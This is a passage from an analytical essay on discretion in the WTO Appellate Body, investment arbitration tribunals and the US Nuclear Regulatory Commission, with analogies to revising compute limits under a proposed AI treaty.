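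American officials objected that the Appellate Body had invented the prohibition and kept changing its reasons. They also argued that Article 17.6(ii) makes sense only if two readings can be permissible at once, and that the Appellate Body had made the article useless by always finding a single correct reading.

This objection is weak against the bed linen ruling, which had solid support in the text, but much stronger against the later rulings. When several panels of trade experts read a provision one way and the Appellate Body reads it another, it is hard to maintain that only one reading is permissible. The Appellate Body could answer that the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation exist to resolve ambiguity, and that a government will always call its own reading permissible. But negotiators had told adjudicators what to do when the text allowed more than one reading, and the Appellate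 Body hardly ever admitted that the text did so. The zeroing rulings were plainly political in the first sense, because they chose between the interests of exporters and those of protected industries, and bound governments that had taken no part in the original case.

### The charges and the defence

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which runs trade policy for the president, listed its complaints in its 2020 *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization*. Some concern procedure. Appeals must end within 90 days, but from 2011 the Appellate Body routinely took longer, in some cases more than a year. Its members kept deciding appeals after their terms expired, under a rule they had written themselves. USTR also accused them of reviewing facts when they had authority only over law, giving opinions on issues they did not need to decide, and treating their own reports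 as binding precedent.

Other criticisms concern how the Appellate Body interpreted the treaties. The rules on subsidies cover payments by "a government or any public body". Several panels had read "public body" as any entity that a government controls. In 2011 the Appellate Body acknowledged that the phrase had a "rather broad range of potential meanings", but held that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. This made it harder for the United States to act against cheap loans and materials from China's state-owned companies. Seven other WTO members, including the European Union, Japan and Canada, shared the American concerns. In a later case, one of the three Appellate Body members hearing the appeal dissented and blamed an "undue emphasis on 'precedent'" for locking in a flawed definition.

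These charges don't all deserve the same weight. The time limit is a rule in Kaplow's sense. Proceedings may "in no case" exceed 90 days, so the Appellate Body broke the rule whatever its reasons were. The ban on adding to rights and obligations is much harder to apply, because deciding whether a ruling adds an obligation requires knowing what the treaty already required, which is the question in dispute. If the text doesn't settle whether zeroing is allowed, a ruling against it adds to the duties of importing countries, and a ruling in favour of it diminishes the protection of exporting ones. A tribunal could resolve this by assuming that states remain free to do whatever they have not clearly given up the right to do. The special standard of review comes close to that assumption, but only for anti-dumping cases.

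Defenders of the Appellate Body start from the same ambiguity. In *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, a survey for the US Congress, Hart and Murrill (2021) report their main arguments that the treaties are vague, that methods of interpretation leave room for judgement, and that the Appellate Body lacked resources. In 2016 all of its living former members wrote that a state's disagreement with a ruling "does not necessarily mean" the Appellate Body had exceeded its mandate. An appeal tribunal also can't send "public body" back to the negotiators to define. It has to decide for one side, and either decision fills the gap in the treaty.

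Both sides appeal to the stalled negotiations. USTR complained that members had agreed no substantive new rules since the WTO began, though they did reach an agreement on customs procedures in 2013. It argued that governments had stopped bargaining because they could get what they wanted by suing. But the causation may run the other way. When 160 or so governments can't agree on new text, adjudicators have to apply old text to problems its drafters did not foresee, and nobody corrects them afterwards. Negotiations did not revive after the Appellate Body closed. In November 2026, seven years later, Britain's ambassador warned of a "persistent failure to achieve progress", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Statement for Trade Negotiations Committee* (2026). This counts against USTR's explanation, though rising geopolitical tension could have kept the talks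 stalled anyway.

USTR also pointed out that the United States had faced 155 complaints, more than any other member, and that up to 90% of those pursued ended in a finding against it. These figures are weak evidence of bias, because governments, like litigants in American courts, tend to pursue the cases they expect to win. The United States has also filed more complaints than any other member, 124 by the count in the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

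Individual members' opinions are anonymous, so researchers can't easily check whether members' preferences drove the rulings, and they can't repeat the test that Segal and Cover ran on Supreme Court justices. Anonymity also gives some protection against strategic voting, since a government that dislikes a ruling can't be sure which members to punish for it.

### Emptying the bench

American presidents of both parties used the power over appointments. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, whom the United States had put forward. In 2014 it opposed James Gathii, a Kenyan candidate. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean academic, and objected to "abstract discussions" in the rulings he had worked on. Someone else eventually filled each seat.

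The first Trump administration went further and blocked every appointment. Members' terms ran out, and on 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body no longer had the three members it needed to hear an appeal. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

Appellate Body members could have tried to save the institution by ruling more cautiously after 2016. Lester quotes American officials' complaint that, despite US action on appointments under two presidents, the Appellate Body "did not change its approach". Alter's account of trustees would predict this. But the evidence comes from the American side, which had a reason to portray the Appellate Body as unwilling to change, and nobody knows what the members would have decided without the threat.

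The treaty still guarantees a right to appeal, and the Dispute Settlement Body may not adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. A government that loses before a panel can therefore file an appeal that nobody will hear, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". The report never becomes binding, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

Published counts of these appeals differ, mostly because of their dates. The Hinrich Foundation (2025), which studies trade policy, gave a figure of 22 in August 2025. In September 2026, the Mail & Guardian cited the head of the WTO's legal division for a total of 25, including four from the past year. That implies 21 in September 2025, one fewer than the foundation's figure, so dates do not explain the whole difference. A total may also depend on whether it includes appeals already waiting when the Appellate Body closed, appeals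 the parties later dropped, or several complaints about the same measure.

WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala insists that the system still functions, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Governments have brought 55 new disputes since the closure. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* (March 2026) reports her statement that over the previous two years members had adopted five panel reports without an appeal and the parties had resolved eight other disputes themselves. A loser may accept a ruling because it values the system or needs the winner's goodwill. But losers now comply by choice, and winners may settle for less because they know the loser can avoid the ruling.

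### The interim arrangement

In 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil and others set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members promise one another not to appeal to the Appellate Body while it has no members, which would leave the dispute unresolved. Instead, three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear any appeal, and the parties agree in advance to treat the award as final. The United States cannot veto the arrangement because it is based on an article of the existing treaty that lets any two states choose arbitration.

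By March 2026 the arrangement had 61 members and had settled two appeals. The Hinrich Foundation counts three, because it includes a dispute between the European Union and Turkey, which is not a member but used a version of the same procedure. The foundation noted in 2025 that the United States and India had stayed out. Two or three appeals in six years is few, but Okonjo-Iweala argues that the arrangement does more by keeping its members from blocking rulings against them.

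Its first award addressed the American complaint about deference. Colombia had imposed anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Europe and defended its reading of the Anti-Dumping Agreement. The arbitrators asked whether someone using the accepted methods "could have reached Colombia's interpretation", even if the arbitrators themselves would have reached a different one. They also wrote that treaty interpretation usually involves "weighing, balancing, and choice", which is close to what H. L. A. Hart said about judges deciding cases the law leaves open.

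Lester calls this an olive branch to Washington, though he admits it is hard to know what adjudicators intend. If he is right, the arbitrators were acting strategically in an unusual way, by courting a government that had not joined and had no power over them. But they may simply have found the American reading of Article 17.6(ii) more convincing. Lester thinks a future US administration might accept appeals without a standing pool, with the parties picking arbitrators for each case, as they do in investment disputes. He doubts that recent administrations cared much, because they preferred to impose tariffs under American law. That fits the model, in which blocking appointments does the least harm to a state that can retaliate alone.

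Wider reform has made little progress. In 2022 members promised a fully working dispute system by the end of 2024. They missed the deadline, and a ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome on WTO reform, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). In September 2026 members agreed they first needed to relearn the dispute system's history, as the same blog reported in *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026). One idea under discussion is to make panel reports final, which would abolish appeals and so stop members from appealing into the void.

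On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies, the group's 102nd such proposal. The United States refused again and recalled 56 examples of what it regards as the Appellate Body creating new rights and obligations, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The 132 members, about 80% of the membership, have enough votes to adopt a binding interpretation of a treaty over American objections, but they can't appoint anyone to the Appellate Body.

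### Revising the limits in an AI treaty

Anyone who drafts a treaty on AI faces the same choice of voting rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft in November 2025. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power developers use to train models. The conference version (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that new ways of developing AI could make the agreement less effective. A fixed limit would permit steadily more capable models as developers learned to do more with the same computing power, so a technical body needs the authority to revise it.

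That body's freedom would depend on who could overrule it. If overruling it required unanimity, it could set the limit anywhere between the levels that the most cautious and the least cautious governments preferred. If either the United States or China could reverse a revision alone, the body could change the limit only when both accepted the change.

Appointments could matter even more under an AI treaty. An empty bench at the WTO helps whichever government has just lost a case, but a treaty review body without members would be unable to lower the limit on computing power as training became more efficient. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year. After three years without a revision, developers could build models that would have taken eight times the permitted computing power when the treaty began. A government that wanted looser limits could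 therefore veto appointments and let the existing limit become less restrictive each year.

The treaty could lower the limit automatically each year unless the technical body decided otherwise, but a vacancy would then favour the more cautious governments. Letting members stay until successors arrive would favour neither side. The Appellate Body tried something similar when it let members finish their appeals after their terms ended, and USTR condemned the practice because the states had never agreed to it. The treaty would therefore need to include such a clause from the start. The parties could also appoint members by a three-fourths vote, which would have been enough to refill the Appellate Body. But the United States or China could then lose a vote on who sets the limit, and might leave the treaty rather than accept the result.

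## Investment treaty tribunals: arbitrators chosen by the parties

A foreign company that believes a government has mistreated its investment can often claim damages before three private arbitrators. The company picks one, the government picks another, and the third, who presides, usually needs the approval of both sides. A government can't paralyse the tribunal by keeping a seat empty, as the United States did with the Appellate Body, because an outside authority will fill it. But the parties have far more influence over who decides their case than litigants do at the WTO or in American courts.

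### How a company sues a government

A company with a complaint against a foreign state once had to persuade its own government to take up the case, and powerful governments sometimes sent warships. States signed investment treaties partly to replace such pressure with law. According to *Understanding Investor-State Dispute Settlement (ISDS)*, a guide by the Nigerian law firm Templars, Germany and Pakistan signed the first bilateral investment treaty in 1959, and hundreds more followed. A 1965 convention set up the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. ICSID's rules now govern about two-thirds of investor-state cases.

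In a typical modern treaty, each state offers in advance to arbitrate with investors from the other. An investor accepts the offer by filing a claim and, as *Missing Masters* (2026) points out, does not need its home government's approval. Each side appoints one arbitrator. The two sides then choose the tribunal's president jointly, or leave the choice to their two arbitrators or to an appointing authority. The tribunal dissolves when the case ends, and its members return to a market where the same person may be an arbitrator in one dispute and a lawyer or paid expert in the next.

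### What counts as fair and equitable

Most investment treaties promise "fair and equitable treatment" and don't define it. The legal scholar Chen argues that arbitrators use substantial discretion and make policy judgements when they apply such provisions.

A case against Mexico shows how tribunals gave meaning to a treaty clause promising fair treatment. A Spanish company, Tecmed, ran a hazardous waste landfill in northern Mexico until 1998, when the environmental agency refused to renew its permit after local protests. In 2003 a tribunal held that fair treatment meant acting transparently and respecting the "basic expectations" on which an investor had relied. It ordered Mexico to pay $5.5 million. The clause mentioned neither expectations nor transparency, but later tribunals cited the passage so often that "legitimate expectations" became the main test of fairness.

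Tribunals then had to decide which expectations were legitimate. Some required a specific promise to the investor, while others thought a general law could be enough. In *Saluka v. Czech Republic* (2006), the arbitrators added that no investor can expect the law to stay the same, so a tribunal must weigh the investor's expectations against the state's right to regulate. Each answer introduced another open-textured term. Awards do not bind later tribunals, but lawyers and arbitrators still rely on them, so this is policy-making in the first sense. The arbitrators were deciding how to divide the cost of a change in regulation between taxpayers and investors.

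Investment tribunals have not always agreed with one another. After Spain cut its subsidies for renewable energy, investors in three neighbouring solar plants in Andalusia sued under the same treaty. In 2018 a tribunal awarded the investors in two of the plants more than €100 million. In 2019 another tribunal rejected a claim by investors in the third. The two groups had invested at different times, but there was no higher court to decide whether that difference should have mattered.

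### Little review, strong enforcement

The ICSID Convention rules out appeals, so the loser cannot challenge an award just because the tribunal got the law wrong. The loser can ask a committee of three other arbitrators to annul the award, but only if the tribunal was improperly set up, manifestly exceeded its powers, seriously departed from a basic rule of procedure or failed to give reasons, or if one of its members was corrupt.

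Annulment does little to help a losing state, as Argentina's experience shows. Argentina froze gas tariffs during its economic crisis of 2001–2002, and an American investor, CMS, won $133 million over the freeze. Argentina had relied on a treaty clause that protects emergency measures. In 2007 an annulment committee found that the tribunal had made clear errors of law on that defence but concluded that it had no power to correct them, so Argentina still owed the full amount. Another tribunal, hearing a claim over the same crisis under the same treaty, had excused Argentina from liability for about 17 months.

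The winner of an arbitration can enforce the award in almost any country. Mondaq's *ICSID's Landmark First Study Of Contract-based Arbitration* counts 158 states in ICSID's enforcement system, each of which must treat an order to pay money as if its own courts had issued it. Awards made outside ICSID are widely enforceable under a separate convention, but courts in the country where the arbitration took place can set them aside on limited grounds. Collection can still take years, because laws on state immunity protect embassies and much other government property. Spain has resisted paying awards over its subsidy cuts, and investors have pursued it through courts in the United States, Britain and Australia.

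The choice of arbitrators carries unusual weight because an investment tribunal's first reading of the law is usually also the last, and the winner can enforce the award abroad. By contrast, a higher court can correct an American trial judge, and the Appellate Body could correct a WTO panel. A party that wants to influence an investment tribunal's decision has to do so mainly at the beginning, when it appoints an arbitrator and negotiates over who will preside.

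### Do arbitrators favour investors?

Normally only investors can start these cases, so arbitrators as a group have a financial reason to keep investors interested in suing. Gus Van Harten, a Canadian law professor, looked for signs of this incentive in 140 cases up to May 2010 and summarised his results in IISD's *Pro-Investor or Pro-State Bias in Investment-Treaty Arbitration?* (2012). He examined questions about a tribunal's jurisdiction that treaties often leave unanswered or ambiguous, such as whether a minority shareholder can sue when the treaty doesn't mention such claims. He did not count wins.

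In 515 rulings on which claims could proceed, arbitrators gave the broader answer, which allows more claims, 76% of the time. They did so in 92% of rulings on claims by minority shareholders, but in only 50% of rulings on whether investors could borrow procedural rights from other treaties. With other factors held constant, the estimated chance of a broad answer was 98% for American claimants and 69% for claimants from outside the four large Western economies analyzed separately. German claimants did no better than those from outside the four.

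These numbers are consistent with bias, but they would be stronger evidence of it if anyone knew what share an impartial tribunal would have reached. A government has good reason to raise even a weak objection to jurisdiction, since success would end the case cheaply, so tribunals may have rejected most objections because they were weak. They may also have been following earlier awards. Van Harten called the evidence tentative and said it did not establish bias in any individual or case.

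An early version of Michael Waibel and Yanhui Wu's study of arbitrators' backgrounds found that arbitrators with private-sector careers, and those whom investors had repeatedly appointed, were more likely to accept jurisdiction. A later version used data on 500 arbitrators in ICSID cases. Polanco Lazo and Desilvestro (2018), in *Does an Arbitrator's Background Influence the Outcome of an Investor-State Arbitration?*, report that its main result was that decisions correlated only weakly with an outside measure of each case's legal strength, but strongly with the arbitrators' policy preferences. Whether an arbitrator came from a developing country had the most prominent effect. These results would be direct evidence that preferences drive decisions if the measure of legal strength is sound, but a poor measure could correlate weakly even with decisions based on the law.

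Donaubauer, Neumayer and Nunnenkamp (2017), in *Winning or Losing in Investor-to-State Dispute Resolution*, focused on the president, who has the deciding vote when the two party-appointed arbitrators disagree. They used a United Nations database of 739 cases and scored each arbitrator by the number of past appointments by investors minus the number by states. Investors won 39% of the cases. Their chance of winning rose by about 8 percentage points when the president's score was one standard deviation higher, and by nearly 10 points when the investor's own appointee had one standard deviation more experience. That appointee's record of siding with investors made no reliable difference, perhaps because everyone already expected it.

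The three economists see partiality as the only reason a president's past appointments would affect a case. But both sides normally accept the president, and whom a government accepts may depend on the strength of its case or the quality of its lawyers. The score also can't show whether an arbitrator sincerely reads treaties broadly or hopes for more work.

Nunnenkamp's *Investor-state dispute settlement* used the same database and found no compelling evidence of systematic bias. According to its summary, states' appointees lean towards states at least as much as investors' appointees lean towards investors, and even biased tribunals more often decide for the state. The two results are compatible. For example, if investors won 45% of cases under presidents who lean their way and 33% under the others, with equal numbers of cases in each group, states would win most cases in both groups and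 61% overall, but the choice of president would still change an investor's chance of winning by 12 percentage points. Nunnenkamp also found that developing countries had a harder time defending themselves, especially before presidents who leaned towards investors.

Investors' success rate depends on how researchers count cases that end without a ruling. The database contained 125 wins for investors, 173 for states, 48 discontinued cases and 114 settlements. Investors' success rate is 42% if only rulings count, and 36% if discontinued cases count as wins for the state. If settlements also count as successes for investors, it rises to 52%. States probably pay something in many settlements, but the terms are often secret. When Donaubauer and colleagues treated settlements as a middle outcome, the effect of the president's record remained.

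The database was also missing the names of 388 of the 2,217 arbitrators expected at three per case, mostly in pending, settled or discontinued disputes. In *The Politics of International Investment Arbitrators* (2014), the arbitration specialist Catherine Rogers adds that many awards are not available and that researchers oversimplify outcomes. Most datasets count an investor who claims $1 billion and receives $10 million as having won. She also warns that many researchers who study investment arbitration work in it or campaign about it, and points out that Van Harten had proposed a permanent investment court well before he published his study.

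Polanco Lazo and Desilvestro examined 541 arbitrators and generally found no decisive link between their backgrounds and case outcomes. Together, the studies give stronger evidence that the choice of tribunal president matters than that the whole system favours investors.

### What a dissent is worth

Dissents are better evidence of whom an arbitrator wants to please. Unlike a dissent in an American court, a dissent on an investment tribunal can't lead to an appeal, and later tribunals seldom cite it. Yet in *A question of impartiality*, Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay (2020) studied 117 dissents and found that the losing party's appointees wrote them about three times as often as other arbitrators did.

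In *Dissenting for career advancement*, Peinhardt and Miller (2026) followed 472 arbitrators through 4,472 appointments between 1993 and 2022 and compared the jobs each person held before and after a first dissent. Only 14% of cases had a dissent, and most arbitrators never wrote one.

| Role in a later case | Change in likelihood after a first dissent (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Arbitrator appointed by a state | +28 |
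| Arbitrator appointed by an investor | +11 |
| President of the tribunal | −17 |
| Lawyer for an investor | −10 |
| Lawyer for a state | −8 |
| Expert witness | −4 |

Dissenting in favour of the investor made an arbitrator 19 percentage points more likely to be appointed by an investor later, and dissenting in favour of the state made a later appointment by a state 27 points more likely. A dissenter therefore becomes more attractive to one side but less acceptable as a tribunal president, who has to satisfy both. The financial cost may be large, since lawyers can earn considerably more from a case than arbitrators, who received about $200,000 on average in ICSID cases.

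The changes in the table add up to zero because the model estimates which role a person has in a case, given that the person has one. It therefore can't show that dissenters get more work overall. The estimates are also imprecise, and the 28-point increase could plausibly be anything from 13 to 42 points. Peinhardt and Miller acknowledge that their finding is a correlation, and that some dissenters' views were already well known.

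An arbitrator may also dissent because she believes the majority is wrong, and a government may then hire her because it likes her view. She would be rewarded just as much as someone who had dissented to advertise herself. The study is good evidence that the market gives arbitrators an incentive to behave strategically, but weaker evidence that they respond to it. It would help to compare them with arbitrators close to retirement, who have less to gain. If those arbitrators dissented just as often for the party that appointed them, career motives would look less important.

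Even that would not rule out unconscious loyalty. In an experiment by Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev, which Peinhardt and Miller cite, arbitration professionals tended to favour whichever side had appointed them, whatever they had believed beforehand. When each side appoints an arbitrator, these loyalties can partly cancel out, but an AI auditor whom the developer alone chooses and pays would have no opposing appointee to offset this bias.

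### The NAFTA governments overrule their tribunals

States can also change the standard that tribunals apply. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), a commission of the Canadian, Mexican and American trade ministers could issue interpretations that bound tribunals. It issued one in July 2001, after governments had lost several cases under Article 1105, which promised investors treatment "in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment".

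Three of those cases had widened Article 1105. In *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), the tribunal read a duty of transparency into it. In *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000), a majority held that discrimination against a foreign company, which another article prohibited, also breached Article 1105. In April 2001, the tribunal in *Pope & Talbot v. Canada* held that investors were entitled to fairness in addition to what international law already required.

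The NAFTA Free Trade Commission's *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001) rejected the last two readings. It declared that fair and equitable treatment requires nothing beyond the minimum that customary international law guarantees to foreigners, and that a breach of another provision does not establish a breach of Article 1105. The ministers had to act unanimously, a requirement that usually protects an adjudicator in the model of override. But investors had sued all three governments, and all three preferred a narrower reading than the tribunals had adopted, so none had a reason to refuse.

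Canada wrote to the *Pope & Talbot* tribunal about the note ten days after the commission issued it, while the tribunal was still deciding how much Canada owed. In 2002 the arbitrators replied that the note looked more like an amendment to the treaty than an interpretation, and the commission had no power to amend the treaty. They avoided a confrontation by finding that Canadian officials had treated the company badly enough to breach even the note's narrower standard, and awarded the company about $460,000.

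Later tribunals accepted the note but disagreed about what customary law requires. In *Mondev v. United States* (2002), the arbitrators held that custom had developed since the 1920s and that a government could breach it without behaving outrageously. In 2009, the *Glamis Gold* tribunal required something close to outrageous conduct for a breach. A year later, the arbitrators in *Merrill & Ring v. Canada* described a customary standard almost as broad as the one the ministers had tried to abolish. The ministers had more success with a provision that was close to a rule, which stopped tribunals from treating a breach of another article as automatically a breach of this one. On fairness itself, the note replaced one vague standard with another, and the arbitrators kept much of their discretion.

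The note also raised a problem of fairness to the investors. The United States was defending a claim by Methanex, a Canadian methanol producer, when its trade representative signed the note, which helped the defence. The tribunal eventually accepted the note and dismissed the claim in 2005. Few national legal systems would allow ministers to overrule adjudicators in pending cases to which their governments are parties. Without this power, however, three elected governments would have had to renegotiate the treaty to correct what they all regarded as a misreading.

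### Proposals for a permanent court

Since 2017, governments have been negotiating reforms in a working group of UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law. In 2023 UNCITRAL adopted one code of conduct for arbitrators and another for judges on any future investment court. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the arbitrators' code limits when someone can serve as arbitrator in one case and as lawyer or expert in a closely related one. It applies only where a treaty or the parties adopt it, and it doesn't change the parties' right to appoint arbitrators.

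A more ambitious proposal would abolish that right. UNCITRAL's *Draft statute of a permanent tribunal for international investment disputes* (2025) provides for salaried members. States would elect them by a two-thirds majority from candidates approved by a screening committee. Members would serve a single term, provisionally nine years, and could finish their cases after it ended. Only a three-fourths vote of their colleagues could remove them. No single state could leave the tribunal without members, and no member could earn reappointment by pleasing anyone, although the member states would still set salaries and the budget. A separate draft would create an appeals tribunal.

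Opponents of the proposed court reply that it would replace one bias with another. Mondaq's *Investment Arbitration* objects that states, which are normally the defendants, would collectively choose every judge, with no equivalent role for investors. But governments already appoint the judges who hear claims against them at home, and many of the voting states would have their own investors to protect abroad. Still, the objection has some force, because all the voting states could be sued, as in NAFTA, and might prefer candidates who read "fair and equitable" narrowly.

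The working group discussed the draft statutes in Vienna in March 2026, and delegates met again in Viet Nam in September, according to IOMed (2026), an international mediation organisation that attended. ICLRC's *Progress of ISDS Reform* reports that the plan is to finish in 2027. Even then, the court would hear only disputes that states had agreed to send to it. The European Union and Canada included a similar court in their 2016 trade agreement, but it can't open until the remaining EU countries ratify the treaty.

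## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and "adequate protection"

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether nuclear power plants in the United States are safe enough to build and run. The Atomic Energy Act requires it to ensure that they provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", but Congress has never defined the phrase. Unlike an investment tribunal, the NRC is permanent and writes general rules as well as deciding individual cases. It also enforces its own decisions by fining a plant's owner or ordering the plant to shut down.

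### Five commissioners and their licensing boards

Congress created the NRC in 1974 to take over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also been promoting nuclear power. The president nominates five commissioners, whom the Senate confirms, and chooses one of them as chairman. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Under the statute, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

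The NRC's engineers review each licence application. If neighbours or campaigners raise a specific objection that meets the NRC's rules, a licensing board of three judges holds a hearing. One judge is usually a lawyer and the other two are scientists or engineers. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court. Congress can change the standard by amending the Act.

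### From words to numbers

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the NRC came under pressure to explain how safe a plant had to be. In 1986 it set safety goals in a policy statement. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The NRC set the same ratio for cancer deaths among people living within ten miles.

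About 5 in every 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so 0.1% of that risk came to 5 in 10 million. At that rate, the plant could add an average of one death among 10,000 neighbours every 200 years. Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000 people a year, so the goal for cancer came to 2 in a million.

Engineers can estimate a plant's risk by working out how often pumps, valves and operators might fail together, though the estimates are very uncertain. The commissioners could not use such calculations to decide whether the limit should be 0.1% rather than 1% or 0.01%. They chose 0.1% because they judged that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry about a risk that small. The choice was reasonable, but it was policy-making in the first sense.

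The form of the goal also involved value judgements. Setting the goal as a percentage ties nuclear safety to unrelated dangers, so if drug overdoses raised accidental deaths by a fifth, a literal reading would let plants become a fifth more dangerous. Because the goal concerns an average individual, it allows the same risk per person whether 1,000 or 100,000 people live nearby. For the 10,000 neighbours, one death every 200 years counts the same as an accident that kills 50 people every 10,000 years.

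The goals guide the NRC when it writes rules but do not define adequate protection. According to an article from the American Nuclear Society, neither the courts nor the NRC has thought it practical to define the legal standard with numbers, and the NRC can apply it case by case. The article quotes Commissioner William Ostendorff, who thought most issues before the commission came down to how much risk its members were willing to accept.

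### When cost counts

A "backfit" is a change to a plant that already has a licence. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that it would order a backfit only if the change substantially improved safety and the benefits justified the cost. The rule exempted changes that a plant needed to meet the existing standard of adequate protection. But the NRC said it would still consider costs when deciding whether to make that standard stricter.

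The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a watchdog group, challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which struck it down in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The judges read the Atomic Energy Act as creating two tiers of protection. The NRC must secure adequate protection whatever it costs, and may not consider cost when it decides what "adequate" means. It may also require more than adequate protection, and may weigh costs as it likes when doing so. The judges relied partly on the commission's own reasoning in a 1973 case that a plant is "no safer because it is needed".

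Under the ruling, whether the NRC can order a safety measure that costs more than its benefits are worth depends on whether the commissioners classify it as necessary for adequate protection. Suppose a new safety device would cost $20 million per plant, and the NRC's staff value its benefits at $5 million. If three of the five commissioners decide that adequate protection requires the device, every plant must install it, whatever it costs. If three decide instead that it goes beyond adequate protection, the NRC's own rule forbids them to order it, because the cost exceeds the benefits.

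Commissioners who think a device is too expensive can't give that as their reason for calling existing protection adequate. But they can reach the same result by concluding that the plants are already safe enough, and a court would find it hard to prove cost had influenced them. The NRC rewrote its rule in 1988 to follow the judgment, and UCS sued again, asking for "objective criteria" to separate the two tiers. The D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule without such criteria in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989).

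### Votes after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A year later the NRC ordered American plants to prepare portable pumps and generators for such a disaster, and older reactors of similar design to improve their pressure-relief vents. It classed both measures as necessary for adequate protection, so neither had to pass a cost test. It also ordered better gauges for spent fuel pools. Most commissioners would not call the gauges necessary for adequate protection, so they exempted that order from the backfit rule instead.

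The NRC's staff then proposed filters to trap radioactive material if operators had to open the vents. The staff did not claim that adequate protection required filters, so the filters had to pass the cost test. The benefits the staff could quantify fell short of the cost, and they relied partly on benefits they could not quantify. In 2013 the commissioners declined to order filters and asked for more study, and in 2015 they dropped the idea.

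The commissioners split most clearly in January 2019, over a rule that made the emergency preparations permanent. Plant owners had by then recalculated the floods and earthquakes their sites might face, and some of the new estimates exceeded what the plants could withstand. The staff's draft would have made owners protect their emergency equipment against the new hazards. Three Republican commissioners removed that requirement. They argued that adequate protection did not demand it everywhere, and left the matter to plant-by-plant review. The two commissioners first appointed by President Obama dissented.

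All five commissioners had the same engineering studies, so the vote suggests that their own views affect what "adequate" means. A single vote can't show how often this happens, or whether party or some other difference was responsible. The 2012 orders are evidence against a simple partisan explanation, since a commission with members from both parties agreed to impose expensive new requirements.

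### What courts let Congress delegate

Congress may not give its lawmaking power to anyone else. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has held that a statute complies with this rule if it gives an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court applied this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a challenge to the fees that telephone companies pay to subsidise phone and internet service. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to make the subsidies "sufficient". The Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that "sufficient" sets both a floor and a ceiling, because the agency must raise as much money as the programme needs and no more.

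"Adequate protection" would very probably pass too, since the Court has accepted phrases as loose as "in the public interest". It is less clear that the Atomic Energy Act sets a ceiling, because adequate protection is only the minimum and the NRC can impose whatever stricter safety standards it considers "necessary or desirable".

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judges' deference to federal agencies. But Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress can still delegate a choice to an agency, for instance by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court must then find the limits of the delegation and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. One of his examples was a nuclear law under which the NRC defines a "substantial safety hazard".

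The 1987 ruling had already divided the work in much the same way. The judges decided, without deferring to the NRC, that cost was irrelevant to adequate protection, but they left the commission to decide how much protection was adequate. *Loper Bright* therefore gives courts more control over which factors the NRC may consider, but probably not much more over how safe a plant must be.

### The president's power to dismiss

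In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their important rules to the White House for review, and to follow his and the Attorney General's readings of the law. On 23 May he signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The order also set deadlines of 18 months for deciding on new reactors and 12 months for extending the operation of old ones, as POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) describes. It pressed the NRC to consider economic and national-security benefits alongside safety. An executive order cannot change a statute, so the NRC is still not allowed to weigh those benefits when it judges what protection is adequate.

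The White House said at the signing that the orders would not remove or replace any commissioner, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner with four years left in his term. Hanson said the president had not given a cause, which the statute required. A White House spokeswoman explained the dismissal by saying that organisations are more effective when their leaders work toward the same goals.

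A year later the Supreme Court approved this kind of dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Trump had removed two FTC commissioners because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices held that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from removal. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that officials who write binding rules, judge violations and sue companies use the president's power, so they must answer to him.

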